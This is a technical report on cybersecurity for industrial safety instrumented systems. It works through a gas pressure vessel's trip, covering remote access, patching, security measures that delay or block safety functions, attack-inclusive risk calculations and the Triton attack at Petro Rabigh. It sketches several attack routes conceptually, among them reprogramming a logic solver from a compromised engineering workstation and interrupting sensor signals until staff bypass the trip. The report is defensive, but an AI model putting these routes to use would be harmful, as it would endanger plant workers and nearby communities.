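A separate safety system, often called air-gapped, has its own network, logic solver, software and engineering workstation. The guide calls it a legacy concept. Staff still have to move event records and test results out of the system, and configuration changes and security updates into it. They often use USB sticks, which are hard to protect, according to Control Engineering's *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* (2019). Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at industrial controllers, crossed an air gap on removable media. Chemical Processing's *Cybersecurity* (2022) cites that case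 and adds that many organisations like to call their system air-gapped because it makes the security assessment easier to tick off.

An interfaced system adds a data link, typically a simple serial connection or Modbus, a common industrial protocol. The vessel's trip is interfaced if the status link is its only connection. Owners often believe there is only one link when the safety system is also connected to databases for maintenance, process records or safety documents. Even one link may carry commands. Operators typically use the control system to set maintenance bypasses, which disable a trip during testing. An intruder in the control system might therefore disable the vessel's trip without changing its program.

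In an integrated system, the logic solvers remain separate but share a network, and often an engineering workstation, with the control system. The 61508 Association describes a further step, still rare in 2017, in which control and safety functions run in the same logic solver. The two then inevitably share a zone.

The sources disagree about which layout is more secure. The 61508 Association says that cyber risk increases with integration. Both magazine articles come from product managers at Emerson, which sells integrated systems, and they argue that any layout can be secure. Their best argument is that the owner of a separate system has to maintain two sets of defences, and overworked staff may neglect one. A well-designed integrated system can also send all traffic for the safety functions through a single entry point, whereas an interfaced one might have five to protect.

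This argument has some force for a plant with hundreds of safety functions and a constant need for their data, but less for the vessel, which has one trip and one status display. A single gatekeeper is also a single point of failure. The 2022 article concedes that an integrated system may have more connections to its less critical parts, such as the engineering station, than an interfaced system does.

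Integration also weakens the safety calculation's assumption that pressure rises and trip failures are independent. An intruder on a shared workstation could both close the outlet valve and raise the trip's limit. For the vessel, an interfaced layout could include a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. This would keep the display and remove the route back to the trip. Operators would then have to walk to the cabinet to reset the trip or set a bypass, which some owners would find too inconvenient.

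### The workstation and the remote supplier

Engineers use the engineering workstation to write the logic solver's program, set the pressure limit and load both onto the logic solver. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies that use automation, places the transmitter, logic solver and valve in the "core" safety system and the workstation in the "extended" one, because the trip can close the valve without the workstation. But the workstation can rewrite the core's program, so an attacker who controls the workstation may not need to compromise anything else. The attackers behind the Triton malware used this route in 2017.

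Using the same workstation for control and safety programs makes it more exposed. Control programs change far more often than safety programs, so more people log in and more files arrive. The 61508 Association expects a shared workstation to have access protection against inadvertent changes to the safety program. This stops an engineer from opening the wrong file, but it may not stop an intruder who has the engineer's password. Sharing is now common enough that NAMUR added it to its security assessment for safety systems, according to its *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024). The 2017 version did not cover shared workstations or controllers.

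Remote maintenance connects the plant to a computer that the plant's owner does not control. NCSC describes a plant with a flat network, one without internal divisions, where a contractor who connects to one machine can reach all the others. It recommends that suppliers connect to an intermediary, placed in a buffer network, that relays and records the session. Equipment inside the plant should open the connection outwards, so that the plant does not have to accept incoming connections from the internet, and staff should enable the connection only when they need it. For the most critical equipment, NCSC suggests that owners consider allowing administration only from a keyboard on site.

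For the vessel, a supplier's engineer would have to request a session. An operator would then enable the connection, and a technician at the cabinet would turn the key. Afterwards, the technician would turn it back and compare the running program with the approved copy. This is slow, but a high-pressure trip should rarely need reprogramming. Owners with more frequent remote work can use a dedicated method. *The SeSa method for assessing secure remote access to safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes one that has a standard list of threats and countermeasures and distinguishes between modes of access.

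### What a safety engineer could accept as evidence

No test can show that the vessel's environment has no vulnerabilities, which was Thomas's complaint about the definition. A safety engineer can reasonably ask for a narrower statement of which attackers the team considered, which routes to the trip it examined, what it tried, and on what date. The first two should be in the requirements specification, and the rest has to come from tests on the installed equipment.

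For the vessel, a tester could try to reach the logic solver from the office network, load a changed program with the key in its normal position, and set a bypass from an operator's account that lacks permission. The results should be recorded with the software versions and settings in place, since a later change to a firewall rule could invalidate them. A product certificate cannot replace these tests because it covers only what the product can do. Certification to IEC 61508 also does not help in choosing between layouts, since the 61508 Association expects systems of every layout to have it.

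The engineer also needs evidence of how consistently staff follow security processes. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles* uses maturity levels to grade how reliably an organisation carries out these processes. At the lowest level, staff work in an ad-hoc or undocumented way. A plant at this level might pass every test in March and fail them in June. Useful records include when the company closed the accounts of people who had left, the approvals for past remote sessions, and how long staff took to respond to alarms.

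Independence matters most in an integrated system, where one company may design and test both the control system and the trip. The 61508 Association recommends separate documents, separate test procedures and enough independence among the people involved. Regulators can add an outside view. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued guidance in 2017 for its inspectors of industrial control systems and tested it in inspections between November 2017 and May 2018, according to HSE's *Cyber security*.

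The depth of the assessment should match the target security level (SL). NAMUR designed its assessment so that a company can complete it within a day and without special cybersecurity expertise. This makes it practical for small plants that might otherwise do nothing. For a trip with an SL 3 target, a one-day assessment by non-specialists is weak evidence, because an attacker at that level knows industrial control systems better than the assessor does.

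A clean incident record is weak evidence that the security environment is effective unless the plant could have detected an incident. An owner who has never compared the logic solver's program with the approved copy cannot know that nobody has changed it.

### How countermeasures age

Newly published vulnerabilities can suddenly weaken a countermeasure, and they are becoming much more frequent. VulnCheck, a security company, counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The company says researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck found that this share has stayed stable (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

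A small, stable share of a doubled total still means twice as many exploited flaws, about 1,400 on these figures. This calculation is rough, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other because part of the total's growth comes from more organisations gaining the right to issue vulnerability numbers. Google's analysts use a much narrower count, which also rose, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). These figures cover all kinds of software, so the vessel's owner cannot tell from them how many flaws affect logic solvers.

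The speed of exploitation is a bigger problem for a plant than the number of vulnerabilities. In data from the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which shows them where the flaw was. A patch therefore also helps attackers target plants that have not installed it.

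If the vessel's owner installs patches only at a yearly shutdown, a patch that appears at a random time waits six months on average. Monthly patching would cut the average wait to about two weeks, which is still longer than the week in which most exploitation starts. Patching everything at once would not solve the problem either, because hurried patches can themselves cause outages, as *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) suggests.

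The owner therefore has to decide which equipment to update first. NCSC recommends concentrating on the boundary, because staff can update or replace a modern firewall without disturbing the process behind it. The owner should update boundary devices by default and replace them before the manufacturer's support ends. For the vessel, the owner would update the firewall and the remote-access intermediary first, then the engineering workstation. The logic solver's update could be left until the shutdown, provided nobody can reach the flaw from outside its zone.

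That proviso gets harder to defend over time. NCSC treats obsolete products as untrusted and regards network barriers around them as a temporary measure until the products are replaced on a set timetable. It uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for a device that its owner chooses not to update. The term fits a validated logic solver that a safety team chooses not to update for fifteen years, even if the supplier still issues patches.

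### Monitoring and cryptography

Monitoring a trip is easier than monitoring an office computer. The vessel's logic solver sends the same status message all day, so a programming command at three in the morning stands out. NCSC notes that staff may switch off some alarms during maintenance to avoid false alerts, and an attacker can hide in that period or benefit if nobody switches them on again. It also says that emergency accounts, which bypass normal controls, should set off the most serious alarm whenever anyone tries to use them.

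The plant also needs a plan for isolating itself from outside networks. An owner who learns that a supplier's network has been breached should be able to end that supplier's access while leaving other connections running. NCSC advises testing such plans regularly and checking the contracts, since a supplier that normally works remotely may have to send someone to the site.

Cryptography ages differently, because weaknesses that have always existed in its underlying mathematics can be discovered later. In December 2026, two AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that they had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.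 Both are bringing forward the move of their own systems to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

An industrial plant may use cryptography to protect remote sessions and to check that new firmware comes from the supplier. The vessel's owner cannot yet know whether either use is affected. If one is, the countermeasure was already weaker than the security team believed when it declared the environment effective, even though nobody had made a mistake and nothing in the plant had changed.

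The owner can at least list where the plant uses cryptography and ask each supplier whether the algorithms can be replaced. NCSC calls the ability to replace them crypto agility and wants a product's algorithms to last as long as the product does. A logic solver with a fixed algorithm and twenty years of service left would not meet that expectation. Where encryption is not feasible, as may be the case for some time-critical safety functions, NCSC expects the owner to use other controls and document them.

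### When to reopen the safety review

IEC 61511 requires owners to repeat the security assessment of a safety system periodically. Assessing at fixed intervals catches slow changes, such as a buildup of forgotten accounts, but is too slow for a vulnerability that attackers exploit within a week. Certain events should therefore also trigger a review.

A sensible rule is to involve the safety team whenever an event casts doubt on something the safety evaluation uses. The team does not need to hear about every new password or firewall update. For the vessel, the two teams might agree on the following list.

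| Event | What is in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new connection or remote user | The list of routes to the trip | Review before anyone enables it |
| The trip and the control system start sharing a workstation or network | The independence of pressure rises and trip failures | Reconsider the accident-rate calculation |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the firewall or workstation | The assumption of effective countermeasures | Disconnect or add protection, with a deadline for a permanent repair |
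| An unexplained program change or bypass | Whether the trip works at all | Treat the trip as failed until staff have restored and tested it |
| The supplier ends support, or an algorithm becomes unsafe | How long the assumption will hold | Agree a replacement date |

The fourth event is the most urgent. Dangerous pressure rises occur 0.1 times a year, so the chance of one in any week is about 0.002. The owner tolerates 0.001 accidents a year. Running for one week with a trip that might not work therefore uses up nearly two years of tolerable risk, or about ten weeks' worth if the relief valve works nine times out of ten. Both figures assume that pressure rises occur at their usual rate, but an intruder who has changed the trip's program may also be able to cause one. The owner would therefore have good reason to stop the process before investigating.

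## How can security measures and safety functions harm each other?

A countermeasure can keep intruders out and still make the vessel more dangerous, for instance by delaying a pressure reading that the trip needs. Four months before IEC published TR 63069, Squair asked whether its drafters were assuming that such interactions never happen. Ladkin replied that they had ignored the point and would have to confront it. The published text covers such interactions in its compatibility principle, but the teams still have to know where to look for them.

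*Support for Essential Functions* (2026), from the European rail research partnership EU-Rail, reviews 26 security requirements for railway equipment that either support essential functions or harm them. More than half can harm availability. In most of these cases, the equipment is working correctly and refuses a connection or a login as the requirement specifies.

### A gateway in the trip path

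Suppose the vessel's trip must close the inlet valve within 6 seconds of the pressure crossing the limit. The transmitter, logic solver and valve together take 5.3 seconds, which leaves 0.7 seconds. The security team wants a gateway between the transmitter and the logic solver to check that each reading comes from the transmitter. The gateway normally adds 0.2 seconds, but it adds 1 second when it has to retry a lost message.

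| | Normal operation | Retry |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter, logic solver and valve | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Gateway | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 5.5 s | 6.3 s |
| Against the 6-second budget | 0.5 s to spare | 0.3 s too late |

A test on a quiet network would probably measure 5.5 seconds, and the team would approve the gateway. The safety team therefore has to ask for the worst delay and how often it occurs.

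If one reading in fifty needs a retry, and the safety team counts every late closure as a failure, the trip's failure probability rises from 0.005 to about 0.025:

failure probability = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.02 ≈ 0.025

accident rate = 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 a year

That is one accident in 400 years, two and a half times the rate the owner tolerates, and the trip has dropped from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1. To stay within the tolerable rate, the gateway would have to retry on no more than about one demand in 200. Even a measured retry rate may be an underestimate, because a pressure rise sets off alarms and fills the network with messages, so retries could be most common when the trip has to act.

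Zero trust is the policy of verifying every user and device, even those already inside the perimeter. ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024) warns that an extra authentication step that makes little difference in an office can slow an industrial system or endanger people. Encryption also uses capacity that small field devices can hardly spare, and it can hide an attack from software that inspects network traffic.

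As a compromise for links to field devices, ISAGCA suggests using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, with its encryption turned off. The receiver can still detect an altered message, but an eavesdropper can read it. This would suit the vessel, whose trip has a high target for integrity and a low one for confidentiality. It would reduce the processing load, but lost messages would still have to be resent.

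More simply, the vessel's owner could run a dedicated cable from the transmitter to the logic solver and lock both ends away. An intruder would then need physical access to the cable, and the trip would keep its 0.7 seconds. ISAGCA mentions that safety may require physical separation where a security team would otherwise rely on software.

### Blocked messages

A firewall with a wrong rule can block a pressure reading. An expired or revoked certificate can do the same less visibly. A certificate is a digital document that proves a device's identity. It expires on a set date, and the issuer can revoke it earlier, for example after a theft.

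Under the railway specifications, a device must end any communication that uses a revoked certificate. It must also refuse to open a new connection if it has no valid revocation information. An outage at the server that supplies this information could therefore keep two working devices from connecting. Devices must refuse a partner whose name or address does not match its certificate, so one typing error in a configuration file can cut a link.

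EU-Rail's remedy for such typing errors is to train the staff, which should make the errors rarer but doesn't reduce their effect when they occur. EU-Rail's technical remedies are stronger. Devices request a new certificate a set number of days before the old one expires. Where a safety connection has two channels, the device reconnects them one at a time, so the other channel can carry messages. Each network interface used for safety communication also has its own certificate, so renewing the certificate on one interface doesn't disturb another.

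Security rules can also interfere with replacing a device. The railway network blocks any device whose serial number is missing from the asset inventory. If the vessel's owner adopted the same rule, the network might reject a new logic solver installed at night to replace a failed one. The owner would need to add spares to the inventory in advance or give someone on duty at night permission to update it.

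### Locked accounts

Most office systems lock an account after several wrong passwords and lock the screen after a few idle minutes. Either can be dangerous in a control room. An operator who mistypes a password during a pressure rise could be locked out and unable to respond. An attacker who knows the operator's user name could also enter wrong passwords to cause the lockout.

Security staff can even lock themselves out. The trade magazine Food Engineering describes an IT team that secured a server for operators' screens so tightly that nobody on the team could get back in, and they had to reinstall and reconfigure the whole system. In another case, a contractor could not install updates because the IT team was unable to grant access. Neither case was an emergency, and the reported harm was mainly lost time and reduced capability, whereas the vessel's operators would have only seconds to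 respond to a dangerous pressure rise.

Under Part 3-3 of IEC 62443, operators' workstations should therefore not lock automatically if operators need them for an immediate response. The owner can make up for this by restricting who may enter the control room. The railway specifications do require screens to lock, but a supervisor must be able to override the lock for a limited time on any screen that controls an essential service.

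### Scans, updates and restarts

Security teams scan networks to find devices and their known vulnerabilities. The scanner sends many requests in quick succession, some of them unusual. An office computer can usually handle them, but an old controller with a small processor may be so busy answering that it falls behind on its control tasks, or it may crash. Antivirus checks can also take processing time from the control program.

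Limits on traffic and processor use reduce this danger. EU-Rail requires devices to cap the resources that security functions use, and to work normally again after a flood of traffic. To test recovery, it recommends saturating the network for at least a minute and checking the device 30 seconds later. A plant could run a similar test on a spare logic solver before anyone scans the live one. A logic solver that stopped responding during the flood would miss the vessel's 6-second budget even if it passed the recovery test, so the safety team would also have to test the trip during the flood.

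Updates can harm a safety function by changing software that the safety team has already validated. A patch that fixes a vulnerability in how the logic solver handles messages might also change how long its program takes to run. If the program then needs an extra second, the trip exceeds its time budget, as it did with the gateway. Other countermeasures can interfere with an update. Some devices run only the programs on an approved list, and EU-Rail notes that staff typically have to change this list when they update software unrelated to safety. If they forget, the device may block the new version.

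Many updates also take the device out of service while they install. For this case, EU-Rail points to an IEC 62443 rule that lets staff update a safety system only when its configuration mode is on. The rule prevents unannounced updates during normal operation, but it does not protect the process during a planned update, so the owner has to stop the vessel or provide another safeguard.

A restart on one computer can also disturb another. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia, and Unit 2 went into an emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reports that the computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems.

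When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel rods and shut the reactor down, according to a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited by The Washington Post. Phillips, speaking for the company, told Krebs that the engineer did not know that the software would synchronise the two networks, or that restarting one machine would force a reset in the other. The company had noticed the connection while looking for cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet acted on it. Engineers later removed all network connections between the affected servers.

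The incident is evidence that hidden connections can let an update on one computer affect safety systems. Nobody attacked the plant, and as far as the published account shows, the update was not a security patch. However, a security patch that forced the same restart would have had the same effect, and a review limited to the updated computer could have missed that effect. The safety systems erred on the safe side rather than failing to act. Removing the connections solved the safety problem and also closed a route for intruders.

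### The rules that protect essential functions

IEC 62443's general rule is that security must not come at the expense of essential functions. The introduction to Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), advises against any measure that could cause the loss of an essential function or an emergency procedure. It adds that office security measures, as companies often deploy them, can do this. The temporary loss of a non-essential function, such as engineering support in some plants, may be acceptable.

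ISAGCA counts the control function and the operator's ability to monitor and operate the equipment as essential functions, along with safety functions. It advises against any security measure that would defeat the plant's backup arrangements, or whose failure would stop production or take away the operators' view or control of the process.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2, which cover whole systems and individual components respectively, apply this idea to particular countermeasures.

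| Countermeasure | What it normally does | Limit that protects essential functions |
|---|---|---|
| Login limits | Lock an account after repeated failures | Operator workstations needed in an emergency should not lock automatically |
| Permissions | Allow each user only certain actions | From SL 3, a supervisor can override them for a set time |
| Security log | Records logins, changes and errors | A log failure must not stop essential functions |
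| Flood protection | Limits the effect of excess traffic | Essential functions continue, if necessary in a reduced mode |
| Tests of security functions | Check that the protection works | Tests during normal operation may be unsuitable for safety systems |

These limits determine what a countermeasure may do when it fails. A log that runs out of space may overwrite its oldest entries, which keeps the equipment running. Part 4-2 also allows a device to stop logging. In both cases the security team loses information it might need after an attack, so it should arrange an alert before the space runs out.

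Closing a zone's boundary can stop an intruder, but it also cuts the zone off from outside services. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a control-room software package, lists two enhancements to boundary protection that do this. In "island mode", a zone is disconnected from other networks, for instance during an attack. A boundary set to "fail close" blocks traffic when its own protection breaks down. In either case, the plant may need its own copies of the servers that look up addresses or issue certificates, or its devices will gradually lose contact with each other.

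Cutting off the office network should not make the vessel less safe. If the status link were cut, the pressure reading would still reach the logic solver and the trip would still work, but the operators could no longer see whether it was working. A separately wired lamp in the control room would keep the most important information available, and the boundary on the status link could then fail closed.

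According to ISAGCA's summary of Part 3-3, security measures may adversely affect the essential functions of high-availability systems only if a risk assessment supports it. An owner could therefore accept a short loss of remote control to stop a serious attack, if someone has assessed both risks. This exception is sensible, but it relies heavily on the assessment. A security team writing it alone might record the 0.2-second delay of the vessel's gateway but overlook retries.

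A draft amendment published by the Greek standards body ELOT, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), may soon change the European wording of the clause on support for essential functions in Part 4-2.

### When safety features help an attacker

Safety features can also weaken security. Besides the emergency password, Hunter lists emergency keys and patches as possible ways in for an attacker. The supervisor override is another, because it has to work quickly for people under stress. A time limit and an alarm would reduce the risk without slowing the supervisor down, since neither has to happen before the override takes effect.

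Maintenance functions also need scrutiny. The railway specifications include a command that wipes a device back to its factory state, so that staff can remove confidential data before disposal. EU-Rail lists the command among the requirements that harm availability, because a wiped device will probably not operate. Its remedies are training and regular checks of who has permission to use the command. A key switch would protect a logic solver better, because an intruder on the network could not turn it.

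An attacker may not need any of these. The vessel's trip, like the safety systems at Hatch, should treat a missing reading as dangerous and close the valve. Anyone who can interrupt the reading can therefore shut the process down, which is much easier than reprogramming the logic solver. ISAGCA notes that a loss of network communication can trigger fail-safe responses, and advises owners to decide in advance how much disruption their equipment can tolerate.

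In the vessel's timing example, any time the logic solver spends waiting for a lost signal to return counts against the 6 seconds, because the pressure might cross its limit at the moment the signal disappears. The solver can wait 0.7 seconds before closing the valve without the gateway, but only 0.5 seconds with it, because the gateway uses 0.2 seconds even in normal operation.

With this waiting limit, a long retry would cause an unnecessary shutdown instead of a missed deadline. The vessel would be safer, but if the gateway needed one long retry a day, the process would stop 365 times a year. The trip is meant to handle a dangerous pressure rise once in ten years. Operators would soon stop trusting the trip, and someone would probably bypass it to keep production going.

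An attacker could bring about the same result on purpose. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a technical report on security threats to machine safety functions, gives the example of an attack on a machine's availability that leads to a safety function being bypassed. On the vessel, an intruder could get the trip disabled without touching the logic solver by interrupting the transmitter's signal every few hours. After a week of false trips, the staff might blame a faulty transmitter and bypass the trip while they wait for a new one.

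The owner can make this harder by forbidding anyone to bypass the trip after unexplained shutdowns until the security team has looked at them. A second transmitter on a separate cable would also help. If the two disagreed or one stopped sending a signal, the logic solver could raise an alarm and run on one transmitter for a limited time, so the attacker would have to interrupt both. The safety team would have to check that running on one transmitter still meets the SIL 2 requirements.

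Provoked shutdowns can also be dangerous in themselves. When the vessel's inlet valve closes, incoming gas may build up and raise the pressure upstream. Engineers who expect one closure in ten years may have accepted this risk, but they should reassess it if an intruder could close the valve ten times in a day.

### Fail-safe and fail-secure

When something breaks, a fail-safe system goes to a state that protects people and equipment, while a fail-secure system goes to one that keeps intruders out. For example, if an electrically locked door loses power, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can escape from a fire, but a fail-secure door stays locked so that a thief cannot get in by cutting the power.

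Safety and security demands conflict less on the vessel than one might expect. Suppose the owner installs the gateway after all and it breaks down. If it fails closed, no readings get through, and the logic solver shuts the inlet valve. This is both safe and secure, but the owner loses production. If the gateway fails open, unchecked readings reach the logic solver and production continues.

If the gateway fails open, anyone able to crash it could remove the protection whenever they liked and then send false readings. This is true even if ordinary breakdowns would leave the readings unchecked for only eight hours every five years. If the gateway fails closed, the same attacker can only cause a shutdown, which is clearly the lesser harm on a vessel full of flammable gas.

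The right choice differs between parts of the same plant, as these examples for the vessel show.

| What fails | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall to the office network | Block all traffic | The trip needs nothing from the office |
| Remote-access intermediary | End the supplier's session | Maintenance can wait |
| Signal from the transmitter | Close the inlet valve after the permitted wait | Nobody can tell whether the pressure is safe |
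| Server that checks operators' logins | Keep the operators' screens working | Operators must be able to see and act, and the control room is locked |
| Check that the trip's program is unaltered | Close the inlet valve and block a restart | The trip may not work |

The team reduces security only at the operators' login server. It can do so because an intruder would still have to get into the locked control room to reach the screens. Without that lock, the team would need another check that does not depend on the server, such as a guard or a physical key.

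The choice is much harder when the equipment has no safe stopped state. For example, the vessel might contain a chemical reaction and rely on a pump for cooling. If the pump's controller detects that someone has altered its program, stopping the controller keeps the altered program from running but lets the vessel overheat, while letting the controller run gives the intruder control of the cooling.

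Part 4-2 allows for such cases. A component that cannot continue normal operation must set its outputs to a predetermined state, which the owner can choose. The output may lose power, hold its last good value, go to a fixed value, or take a value that depends on the current situation. EU-Rail adds that this is normally the safe state and that the safety system normally brings it about. For the cooling pump, fixing the output at full speed would probably be best. Holding the last value would be risky, because the intruder may have set it.

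Something still has to make the pump run at full speed when its controller may be compromised. A simple relay outside the controller could do this, as long as the altered program cannot reach the relay. The security team is unlikely to think of this alone, because it depends on how fast the reaction heats up and whether too much cooling is dangerous. This is the kind of reason ISAGCA repeats advice from NIST, the US standards institute, to include safety experts in the cybersecurity team. The safety experts can judge how long the process can stay in each state, and the security specialists can judge whether an attacker could force it into that state at will. If both available states are unacceptable, the teams have to change the design, because no setting on the existing equipment will make it safe.

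## What happens to a safety function when the security environment fails?

The vessel's accident rate of 0.0005 a year applies to a plant that nobody attacks, because it assumes that pressure rises and trip failures are independent. An intruder who can reach both the control system and the trip can disable the trip and then close the outlet valve, so that the pressure rises while the vessel is unprotected.

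### Adding an attack to the calculation

Suppose that intruders breach the security environment 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years, and that one breach in ten leads to an accident. Both figures are invented. The accident rate now has two parts:

accident rate = (0.1 × 0.005) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015 a year

That is one accident in about 670 years, and the owner tolerates no more than one in a thousand.

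The second part is a conditional risk, calculated by multiplying the rate of breaches by the chance of an accident after a breach. It excludes PFDavg because the failure records of valves and transmitters do not predict what an intruder will do. A safety team that treated the breach as another cause of pressure rises would multiply the breach rate of 0.01 by the PFDavg of 0.005 and add only 0.00005, a twentieth of the conditional figure.

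The usual remedy for a high accident rate is a more reliable trip. Here it hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Design | Random failures | Attacks | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trip, PFDavg 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Better trip, PFDavg 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| Original trip, half as many breaches | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Better trip, half as many breaches | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.00055 |

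Making the trip ten times more reliable moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3, probably at considerable cost, and the total still exceeds the target. Even a trip that never failed by accident would leave the full 0.001 from attacks. Halving the number of breaches reduces the total slightly more than the tenfold improvement in hardware does. A mechanical relief valve, which nobody can reprogram, would reduce both the accidental part and the part from attacks.

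An intruder can disable the trip and wait for an ordinary dangerous pressure rise instead of causing one. If nobody notices for a year, the chance of such a rise in that year is about 0.1. The yearly test might reveal the problem sooner, unless the altered program behaves correctly during the test. Quick detection therefore reduces the conditional figure for an intruder who waits, but does much less against one who closes the outlet valve a minute after disabling the trip.

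### How far to trust these figures

The gap between 0.00105 and 0.001 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any breach rate. If breaches happened once in a thousand years, attacks would add 0.0001, and the original trip would comfortably meet the target. If they happened once in ten years, attacks would add 0.01, which is ten times the tolerable rate, whatever trip the owner bought. An owner who cannot tell which breach rate is closer to the truth cannot base the decision on the total.

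The breach rate is also unlikely to stay constant, and may jump when a flaw becomes public or two countries go to war. The figure of one accident in ten breaches depends on who the intruder is, since a gang that wants a ransom has little reason to release flammable gas. Breaches at different plants are not independent either, because an attacker who has written a tool for one model of logic solver can try it at any plant that uses that model.

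Even so, the form of the sum still holds. The attack term does not contain PFDavg, so improving PFDavg cannot reduce it.

### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method for deciding how reliable a safety function must be. LOPA lists the events that could start an accident and the protections against each, then multiplies the likelihood of each event by the probabilities that its protections fail. The extended version includes two ways to attack the safety system. An intruder can attack it directly, or can first take over the control system and use the data link between the two. The second way may be easier, because the safety system trusts messages from the control system. The probabilities of a breach in the two systems are independent only if that link is absent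 or fully secured.

One study applied the method to the overflow hazard in a simulated chemical reactor, run by a real industrial control system at Qatar University. Without attacks, the safety function needed a risk reduction factor of 113. With a 0.3% chance of a successful direct attack and a 4.3% chance that an intruder in the control system gets through the link, it needed a factor of 500. Both figures lie in the SIL 2 range, so the SIL grade alone would not show the difference, and a function that only just achieved 113 would fall far short of the target. If the chance of a successful direct attack rose above about 0.7%, no safety function could meet the target, however reliable its hardware. The vessel is at the equivalent limit, since a perfect trip would leave exactly 0.001 accidents a year.

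The weak point is the source of the probabilities. Tantawy and colleagues drew on their experience of trying to break into the equipment and on a public vulnerability database, and they present the numbers as an illustration. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on attacks comparable to the failure records for hardware. The result is also sensitive to small errors. Changing the probability of a direct attack by 0.001 moved the required risk reduction by about 15% when the probability was low, and by about 80% near the limit. An analyst would have to know the probability to within about 0.001, but many of the individual attack steps in the example have round values such as 0.1 or 0.5.

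The frequency of attacks is even harder to estimate. *Cyber LOPA* proposes counting attackers by where they start: on the internet, in the office network, in the buffer network or in the control network. For insiders, the analyst would use the number of employees with access and their working hours. This measures opportunity, which is a poor substitute for intent. For outsiders, the paper states that an accurate estimate is impossible and suggests a probability distribution that accounts for the company's prominence and whether attacks on its country are increasing. Engineers who do not want to commit to one number can vary it and see how much the result changes.

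Hunter, the WG 20 member who defended the principle, took the same difficulty as a reason to leave attacks out of the evaluation. But leaving them out gives the same total as setting the breach rate to zero, which for most connected plants is a worse estimate than a rough guess with a wide range.

Under the security levels of IEC 62443, the security team only asks whether an attacker with given skills and resources could reach the trip, not how often someone will try. Testers can check whether the trip is reachable on the installed equipment, but they cannot check the frequency of attempts, which may depend on the defences because attackers tend to choose the easier plant. A target level also stays the same when one alarming report appears, whereas a breach rate might change every month.

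An owner with an SL 3 environment still does not know how likely an SL 4 attacker is, or whether the remaining risk is within 0.001 a year. Security levels are better for choosing countermeasures, but the owner can run the conditional calculation backwards to find out how much the safety case relies on them. Random failures of the vessel's trip use up 0.0005 of the tolerable 0.001, which leaves 0.0005 for attacks. If one breach in ten leads to an accident, the owner can tolerate one breach every 200 years. No plant has records that could show breaches are that rare, and an owner who finds the rate implausible should not rely on the security environment alone to prevent an intruder from causing a gas release.

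### The Triton attack

The best-documented attack on a safety instrumented system took place in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Its safety systems used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which do the same job as the vessel's logic solver. The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, was the first to target a safety instrumented system directly, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*.

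Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, though Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, put their first entry as early as 2014. They got in through a badly configured firewall, and around the end of May they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation, which gave them access to the safety controllers.

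On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one controller, and the refinery stopped for seven days. Julian Gutmanis, who later worked on the response, told a security conference that Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure and should have looked at what was happening elsewhere in the plant. In a statement printed in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that nobody suspected an attack at the time. Cutting the power had erased the memory, so the laboratory could only check whether the processors still performed their safety function. They did, and the laboratory sent them back.

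In both versions, the specialists confirmed that the equipment worked, and the plant restarted without anyone having found out why it had tripped. The intruders had another two months, in which they ran their programs several more times.

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, the safety system shut the refinery down again. This time the malware had affected six controllers, including the one that managed the burners. The engineers in the control room had noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News, which reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents. The outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, by Idaho National Laboratory's figures. Nobody was hurt, but Gutmanis said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

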